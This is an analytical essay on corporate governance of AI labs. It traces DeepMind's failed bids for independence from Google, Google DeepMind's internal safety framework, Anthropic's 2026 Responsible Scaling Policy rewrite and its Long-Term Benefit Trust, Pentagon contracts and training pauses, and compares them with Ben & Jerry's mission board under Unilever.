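Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it for about £400 million, according to press reports. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, because Google wanted the team and they could still refuse to sell. Besides the ethics board, they obtained a ban on military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to a 2015 interview with Hassabis.

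Neither company disclosed who sat on the board. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 that an agreement signed before the sale gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. That was a remarkable concession for a buyer, but it would have left the board with little to do until DeepMind built AGI, because a product launch or a cloud contract would not have triggered the agreement. Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI.

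By later accounts, the board first met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk took part. A few months later he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind. When an outside adviser goes on to fund a competitor, the company has a good excuse to avoid outside advisers. There is no public record of the board stopping or changing anything at DeepMind.

Much of what outsiders know about the founders' thinking comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it probably reflects his view of events more than Google's. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, says Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics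 and safety board.

### The talks about a separate structure

DeepMind's founders considered several ways to become more independent, including a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations with Google were over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

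Google objected because of the money it had already put into the lab. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google had been covering DeepMind's large losses since 2014 and badly wanted a commercial return. Its position was reasonable from an owner's point of view, because the founders were asking Google to keep paying for research while giving up the final say over what was done with it.

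Pressure from outside shareholders can't fully explain Google's refusal. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. They could have backed a more independent DeepMind and won any shareholder vote on it. Founder control protected Google's management from investors, as it now does Anthropic's, but it didn't give DeepMind's leaders the protection they wanted from Google.

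The only other leverage DeepMind's founders had was that they could leave and take researchers with them. OpenAI's staff defeated their board with a similar threat in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and computing power. A new lab run by DeepMind's founders would have needed another investor to pay for its computers, and that investor might have wanted the same control Google did.

If Google had agreed, a nonprofit-style DeepMind would have had its own directors, whom Google could not have replaced at will. But it would still have depended on Google for nearly all its money and computing power, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. If the directors had refused an order from Google, Google could have cut the next year's budget. The structure would have helped most if it had included guaranteed funding for many years.

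### Two panels of outsiders

DeepMind tried independent oversight on a smaller scale at DeepMind Health, which built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. According to a first-person account in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, DeepMind expected criticism when it moved into healthcare because many people disliked the idea of Google getting even more data. In 2016 it therefore appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers, chaired by former MP Julian Huppert.

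The reviewers could question staff, commission audits and publish what they found, but they had no power to stop a project. In their 2018 report, they asked how well DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise to patients. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel had suited a unit focused on Britain and would probably not suit a global one.

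That may be true, but Google could have designed a larger panel. Instead, a reorganisation abolished the panel just as DeepMind was losing its independence from Google. Its members had been the only outsiders publicly asking whether DeepMind could keep that independence. The panel seems to have had every reason to object, but it had no veto or even a right to be consulted, so the reorganisation could proceed without its agreement.

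Google's own attempt to bring in outside advisers ended much faster. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

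The council's failure shows that Google had chosen members without finding out whether its staff would accept them, and that it could dissolve the council immediately. A trust or foundation with legal rights would have been harder to abolish, though disagreements over its members would have been just as likely. We can learn very little from the failure about whether outside advice can make AI safer, because the council gave none.

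The Wire's review of Mallaby's book groups the health panel with OpenAI's nonprofit board and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park as governance experiments that all failed. But OpenAI's directors used real legal power and lost, while DeepMind's reviewers never had any. Only the OpenAI case offers much evidence of what happens when overseers with strong rights meet resistance.

### Internal review in place of independence

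Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 from DeepMind and another research group, and the unit now reviews its own work. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior managers, assesses projects against Google's AI principles, and Legg leads a council on the risks of AGI. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, an unreviewed machine summary of a company statement, also lists a Responsible AI Council with an oversight role. Members of these bodies know the models well and can ask engineers for results the same day, which OpenAI's directors could not count on in 2023, but they work for the company whose releases they review.

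Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets out what the reviewers should look for. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. One example is a model that can carry out cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations without human help. The company tests its models at intervals, with a safety margin so that it notices a dangerous ability before it fully develops. When a model gets close to a level, staff plan how to protect it from theft and prevent misuse. Under the February 2025 version, they must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have an internal governance body approve it before general release.

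This is a fairly developed form of ordinary governance, and much of it would be useful under any structure. An outside trustee would have trouble judging a model without tests like these. The weakness is that the same managers can write the levels, judge the evidence and revise the framework. The 2025 version also warned that Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That is honest about competitive pressure, but it means the framework could weaken just when a rival is moving fastest.

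Alphabet could address some of this by giving its safety reviewers the protections Caputo proposed for OpenAI's, but the reviewers would still answer to a board with no duty to put safety first.

### Influence as a substitute for structure

Without an outside board to protect it, DeepMind's mission has depended heavily on the standing of its leaders, above all Hassabis. The argument for relying on leaders' influence is that a respected leader takes part in decisions early, when plans are still easy to change, while an outside board hears about them late and can only approve or refuse. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for a board, left DeepMind for a policy role at Google at the end of 2019. Hassabis continued to run the lab after the talks failed.

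Hassabis seems to have had real influence over what the lab worked on. People familiar with the episodes have said that he turned down OpenAI's offer of a joint venture on advanced AI around 2019, and that he later gave little priority to a financial trading project that had involved talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. A manager concerned only with revenue might have pursued both, but neither decision was clearly about safety. Hassabis also had strong scientific ambitions and may simply have preferred biology to trading.

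Four later episodes are better tests of influence because in each, commercial or political pressure conflicted with something DeepMind's founders had once wanted.

#### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. Hassabis told Mallaby around then that "this is wartime", according to *Book review*, and Mallaby concludes that ChatGPT's success destroyed companies' incentives to move gradually.

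The merger gave Hassabis more authority but less independence. He now ran the team that built Google's main models, so he had a say in their safety, but he also had to deliver them on time. If DeepMind had been a separate legal entity, its directors could have refused to merge, but it's less clear that they should have. Google could then have built its products at Brain, leaving DeepMind an independent lab with little control over the models that hundreds of millions of people used. A director worried about safety could sensibly have voted for the merger so that Hassabis would be in charge of those models.

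#### The weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed this commitment from its website in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports. In a blog post at the time, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

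So Hassabis was in a position to influence this decision, and he publicly defended the result. He may have changed his mind since 2014, when he and his co-founders insisted on keeping DeepMind's technology away from the military. Since then, war had broken out in Europe and competition from China had grown much stronger. Or he may have opposed the change privately and then supported his employer, as executives usually do. Outsiders can't tell which. This is a general problem with relying on influence as a safeguard, because its successes are often invisible and an executive who loses the argument may have to defend the decision in public.

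An independent board with the right to enforce the terms of the 2014 sale would have had the power and a reason to object, at least over DeepMind's own technology. Google would surely have replied that the merged unit's models were no longer DeepMind's alone. The board might also have accepted the argument about democracies, because a mission to benefit humanity doesn't settle whether an AI lab should work with an elected government's armed forces.

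The effect of dropping the pledge became clearer in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the deal excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to control or veto how the government uses the models. Any guardian of the safety mission would therefore have had to act before Google signed. Corporate structure alone would not have guaranteed a refusal. Mint reports that OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, made a comparable deal, while Anthropic refused.

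#### The safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 and published a short report on the model's safety about three weeks later. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they tested frontier models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise.

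Google said in its defence that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. Nobody has shown that Google skipped a necessary test or that the delay hurt anyone. But the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not make it less capable. Outside researchers had no report to check during the weeks when many people were first trying it.

An independent board would have made the most difference in this episode. With a right to approve releases, it could have required the safety report first, delaying the release by perhaps three weeks. It would also have had a strong reason to do so, since part-time directors rely on written evidence more than managers do. Google could have achieved the same result without a special structure by adopting a rule that no model is released before its safety report, and Hassabis had enough authority to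 propose one. Either he didn't propose it, or he did and was overruled, or he thought the late report didn't matter.

#### Staff protest

Some of DeepMind's employees have concluded that their leaders' influence isn't enough. In May 2024 about 200 of them signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts and create a body to prevent such work. After reports of the coming Pentagon deal, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted in April 2026 to seek union recognition. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they demanded an independent ethics oversight body, close to what the founders had asked Google for twelve years earlier. They also wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

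The vote was 98% in favour, but only existing union members took part, so it doesn't show what most of the office thinks. More than 600 employees across Google, a small fraction of its workforce, signed a separate letter against the Pentagon deal. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over military contracts.

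After talks on voluntary union recognition failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a union officer who said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December staff expected a ballot soon, covering about 1,200 people in London.

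A union would give employees a legal position that the health panel never had and that Google could not end by reorganising a team. But when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would be free to reject an ethics board, so staff would have to put commercial pressure on the company to get one. Some have threatened "research strikes", in which they would stop work on improvements to products such as Gemini.

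These employees suggest that staff can resist commercial pressure as well as add to it. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board that guarded the company's mission, while a group of DeepMind employees wants to create such a guardian. Google's pay may explain part of the difference. Alphabet is so large that one cancelled contract would barely affect the value of a DeepMind engineer's stock, whereas OpenAI's employees had far more money at stake in Altman's return. An independent board at DeepMind might therefore find more support among the staff than OpenAI's board did, at least on military work. There's no comparable sign that they would support a long delay to a model they had spent a year building.

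### When the leader steps back

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff that the change would let him "focus on the big picture" and help influence what comes next, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its operations. He is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He does not have the separate chief executive title that Hassabis held, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

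A Google spokesperson described Hassabis's new role as an expanded one. Three DeepMind engineers disagreed, telling Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. All three spoke anonymously, and they may have had other reasons to dislike it. Google was also under pressure to speed up, since its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors.

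Hassabis may have as much influence on long-term questions as before, and more time for them. But he no longer runs the team that decides whether a model is ready, and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, lacks his reputation and his history with Google's founders. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main focus was delivering the plans for Gemini. If those two aims conflict, no trustee or foundation has the right to intervene.

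Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. He set it up as a public benefit corporation and told The New York Times that, outside a public company, his team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google is an investor in Discovery Loop and will provide its cloud computing.

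## Safety decisions of 2026 in companies with different structures

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop developing AI models that it could not make safe enough, but in the summer it paused some of its training anyway. OpenAI paused training in August and September and shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Meta, which has an ordinary board and no mission guardian, delayed one of its Muse models. These three competitors have different structures and all held something back, so a pause is not by itself evidence that a company's structure protects its safety mission. We also need to know what the company gave up, who made the decision, and whether managers at an ordinary company would have had their own reasons to make it.

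### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* explains that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models become too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's leaders cited this promise for years as evidence that the company would withstand market pressure to rush, according to a TIME article quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

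Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to adopting alone. Protection against theft by state-backed hackers moved into the second group. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, points out that the company kept all its existing safeguards. It gave up a promise about future models, so it can now keep training them even if the stronger safeguards are too slow or too difficult to build.

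Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

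Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Because Hassabis worked for an ordinary corporation and Amodei for a company with a trust above it, their agreement suggests that competition had more to do with the change than Anthropic's structure did.

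The argument about competition may be right, but a company that cared only about profit would also be glad to accept it. A fairer test is whether Anthropic still promises to delay when its rivals are not about to overtake it, and it does so in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

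Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation applies. OpenAI's charter has a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute, the charter has an "assist clause" under which OpenAI would, late in the development of artificial general intelligence, stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead. A company in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that such a promise doesn't apply because its rivals are too close behind or too careless.

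The old pledge was also weaker than it seemed. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep.

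Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He described an "enormous amount of pressure" under the old rules to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a very damaging pause. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself. Trustees and other mission guardians rely on the staff's assessments, so they may get worse information when a rule makes honest findings harmful to the company.

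Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge shortly before keeping it might have required such a delay. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse to other companies, and he may be right. Even so, a promise gives the public little protection if a company withdraws it when keeping it is about to hurt its business.

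An Enterprise AI World headline links the rewrite to threats from the US Department of Defense, with which Anthropic was then in dispute. The threats may have affected the timing but are unlikely to be the main cause, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### The trust's part in the change

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose any changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic didn't mention the trust in its announcement, and the policy's list of changes doesn't record whether the trustees gave any advice. The trustees had no veto, so the board could have dropped the pledge even if they had objected. Their only strong response would have been to replace the directors they had elected.

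The trust was also short of members. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined in January as two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists only three other trustees when Bernanke arrived in July, so three people held the five seats in February. Cuéllar had been one of them for about a month. The trust also did not have the right to elect a majority of the board until February.

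None of this shows that the trustees would have objected. Williams and Freund had no stake in Anthropic's profits, as far as we know, and they went from a rather negative first reaction to a more positive one. Trustees with no financial stake could have changed their minds in the same way. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed, objected and lost, or were never asked.

The new policy gave the trustees one power that their share in the company does not. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then inform the board and the trust. But the board and the trust must both approve it if the case for continuing depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create.

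If Anthropic had a model that could help a skilled team build a new biological weapon, and argued that a competitor's model was just as dangerous, the trustees could refuse to approve the report. Competition encourages this kind of argument, so the trustees have this power where they may need it most. However, managers write the report, and they could avoid needing the trustees' approval by describing the competitor's model as a minor part of their reasoning. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who ensures that the company gets these approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust.

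Timing is another weakness. The trustees approve a periodic report, but Anthropic does not have to publish a new one with each model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, version 3.0 requires it only to publish a discussion of how the model changes the earlier analysis.

Anthropic amended the policy four times by July. The first amendment, on 2 April, clarified that the company might pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On 29 April, the company let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and promised the trustees regular briefings, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Before that, the company only had to consult the trustees about reviewers. These were useful additions, though the changelog doesn't record whether the trustees asked for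 them.

The July amendment was less reassuring. It concerned the threshold at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, which the February version had defined as two years of progress in one. Anthropic now says it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at the old rate and the threshold would not be crossed.

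Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, not a steady trend. That definition is sensible for forecasting, but the company's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold, as does the rule that outsiders must review a heavily redacted report. The narrower definition makes these obligations less likely to apply, although the trust can still ask for a review.

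### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic refused the kind of Pentagon deal that OpenAI and Google accepted. This put at risk both its revenue and its position in a market where government demand is increasingly important.

The governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that structure helps explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI and plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Its directors can therefore justify a profitable contract by the good they will do with the money. Anthropic's trust receives no profits, so the company has to defend a contract as part of its mission to develop AI safely. In their view, this leaves Anthropic less room to call commercial growth a benefit to humanity.

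The theory fits the two companies being compared, but Google is harder to place. It has no foundation or trust, and it accepted a deal, as OpenAI did. Interest in revenue alone could explain both decisions. If structure did matter here, the difference would have to be a mission guardian with no income from the business, since OpenAI has a guardian and still accepted a deal. Anthropic is the only example of that structure.

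Anthropic's people could also argue for a profitable contract on charitable grounds, because it would benefit the company's Public Benefit Fund and the causes to which the founders have pledged their stock. The trustees who elect most of the directors do not hold that stock, which may make them less receptive to the argument. But Eldar and Ørberg infer all this from the companies' incentives and don't describe the trustees taking part in the decision.

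The founders' own convictions could explain the refusal just as well, since they would have been in charge of Anthropic even without a trust. The company may also have expected some employees and customers to approve of it. Eldar and Ørberg think the clash suggests that the stockholders' power to override the trust is for extreme circumstances rather than ordinary business strategy. Investors may have had other reasons not to use that power, such as agreeing with the refusal or lacking the votes.

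Anthropic made both the refusal and the policy rewrite within a short period, so its structure alone can't explain why it was firm in one case and flexible in the other. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic could lose a customer and still train its next model on time, whereas a pause could have let its rivals get ahead. If so, Anthropic is more willing to give up money than speed, and the trust has not yet shown publicly that it can change this.

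### Pauses, a delay and a shelved release

The training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI delayed development. They are the best evidence so far that companies with mission guardians will slow down, but managers at either company could have ordered the pauses without a guardian's help.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and how to proceed with a model's development or release. Sharma reports that a specialist team also studies how each new model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The team's findings can lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use.

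OpenAI's procedure is similar. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that he has approved. But Zico Kolter testified in the spring about the committee's two formal requests for delay, before the pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so his testimony doesn't show whether the committee had any part in them.

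The committee could have influenced the company without a formal order. Managers who expect a committee to stop a release may withdraw it first to avoid an embarrassing dispute. This effect of the structure would leave almost no trace. But managers who were simply worried about the model would have done the same.

No trust or foundation can overrule Meta's management, yet the company delayed a Muse model. This suggests that worries about the consequences of a harmful release, such as lawsuits and lost customer trust, can be enough to make a company hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic had a further reason for caution in the summer of 2026 because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A serious accident would have frightened investors just as the companies needed them, so for a few months commercial pressure may have favoured safety.

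Sharma suggests that before a launch, a board should ask its chief financial officer to estimate how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customers and pay. Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate for that company. Its spending commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $17 billion for every 90 days, and its revenue in the third quarter was also about $17 billion. If Anthropic stopped selling every model for 90 days, it would lose that revenue and still owe most of the committed spending. If it delayed one new model, the loss would be far smaller because customers would keep paying for the old ones.

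A pause to some training is closer to the second case, as is a shelved release if the company can go on developing a successor. Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading AI company would significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses of 2026 do not clearly refute him. To do that, a company would have to let its competitors pull ahead for many months because its safety rules required it.

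### What staff and ordinary procedures achieved

Karnofsky's essay includes some good evidence that safety comes from ordinary governance. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, and handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Staff in many departments had other priorities, but a published goal with the leaders' support and an officer who met the teams regularly got them to work together.

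No trustee had to intervene for this to happen, and a company without a trust could adopt the same methods. Many have done so, at least on paper. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced theirs within months of Anthropic's. The methods worked best on a problem that engineers could solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic changed its rules on the stricter safeguards, which engineers could not achieve that quickly.

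Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff to meet the new safety goals. He admits these are weaker incentives than the threat of having to stop training. Some people at Anthropic have questioned whether the new goals will be as powerful as the old commitments.

Employees can also hold a company to its commitments because they see things that trustees and investors do not. Anthropic's policy lets them report violations anonymously, and it bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. In February, Anthropic promised to show its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. The July amendment reduced that audience to at least 200 people and gave the others a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.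 This is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice if managers leave out something important.

Anthropic employees had helped make the old pledge credible. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong reader recalled that in almost every conversation he had with employees about the policy, they called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. The company changed the policy anyway, and employees would have had more influence if a large group had refused to work on new models.

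The staff letter of July 2026 on pacing AI development is also weaker evidence of employee power than the OpenAI revolt. A letter can show managers what employees want and make it awkward to ignore them, but OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together for Microsoft. Leaving is less likely to help employees who want slower development, since a competitor that would hire them may be moving just as fast. Their old company may even speed up if its most cautious people leave.

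### Two guardians among eight companies

The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers eight AI companies, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have a mission guardian. Five of the others are ordinary for-profit companies. The eighth, xAI, gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation and with it the requirement to report on its public benefit.

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in such an index, that would be poor evidence for their structures. The founders would be a more likely explanation than chance, which would put two particular companies out of eight in the top two places only one time in 28. People who worry about AI risk are more likely both to set up a trust or a nonprofit and to pay for safety research. Either company might have behaved just as well under an ordinary board, at least while its founders stayed.

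The index also records each company's legal structure. If its reviewers give credit for a trust or a nonprofit parent, a higher grade partly reflects the structure itself and isn't independent evidence that the structure changes conduct. The institute's entries rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. For instance, its description of OpenAI repeats the company's claim that its mission and its commercial success advance together, which critics dispute.

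Laws also make the comparison harder, because California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, whatever their structure. Williams and Freund note that much of Anthropic's Risk Reports resembles what is already expected under Californian and European rules. But when they wrote in early 2026, no other leading company explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead with a model.

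The table compares the main decisions with the structures of the companies that made them.

| Decision | What the companies did | Does structure track conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Promising to pause alone | Anthropic withdrew its pledge; the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down alone | No |
| Accepting a Pentagon deal | Anthropic refused; OpenAI and Google accepted | Partly, because Anthropic's guardian has no income from the business, but OpenAI also has a guardian |
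| Holding back training or a model | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did so | No |
| Explaining why development should continue | Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports | Possibly, though the law requires some of the same information |
| Giving a guardian a say over risky models | Anthropic's trust must approve some Risk Reports; OpenAI's committee can halt releases | Yes on paper |

Meta's delay shows that a company doesn't need a mission guardian to hold back a model. Having one didn't stop Anthropic from dropping a major safety promise in its rewrite. The Pentagon case is consistent with the idea that a trust makes refusal easier, but one refusal isn't enough to separate the trust's influence from the founders'.

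More disclosure would help more than having more companies to compare. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Sharma recommends that whenever someone overrides a safety pause, the company record who did it and why before the release. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a similar record of the pauses themselves, with the person or body that ordered each one and the date the Foundation's committee or the trust first heard of it.

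## Two consumer companies: social missions under investor pressure

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's got a mission guardian in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI was founded, and the guardian later sued the company's owner twice. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a social certification but no guardian, and it gave up the certification in the year activist investors arrived. Neither company sells anything dangerous, but both had to choose publicly between a stated mission and investors' money, and enough time has passed to see much of what followed.

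### A board inside a subsidiary

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a second class of stock. The company supported progressive causes and opposed giving growth hormones to dairy cows. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The condition of the sale was an independent board that would protect the social mission.

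According to Fried and Reiter, the board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with Ben & Jerry's chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected the chair and their own successors. Only a majority of the Class I directors could have one of them removed, so Unilever couldn't vote them out even though it owned every share in the company.

The board had primary responsibility for the social mission, which the founding documents set out in 11 priorities, such as sustainability and support for nonprofits. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that most directors reasonably thought inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand. It also divided the company's donations among charities, including the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which was receiving about $5 million a year by 2025.

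Unilever kept all other powers. It ran the finances and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors in good faith. All employees answered to the chief executive. The board could therefore forbid certain things, but it had no staff or budget to act on its own.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open, according to a complaint the board later filed against Unilever. This is the best evidence that the board ever changed an expensive decision, though it is the board's own account.

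### The decision on the West Bank

From the late 1980s, an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, held a license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territory it controls beyond its 1967 borders, including the West Bank. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to end sales in that territory. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the Israeli settlements there. That October an amendment limited Zinger's license to the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location, so he probably could not have stopped selling there without also ending sales in Israel.

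On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had made that decision, but it could not control the wording of the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board had not agreed to. The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

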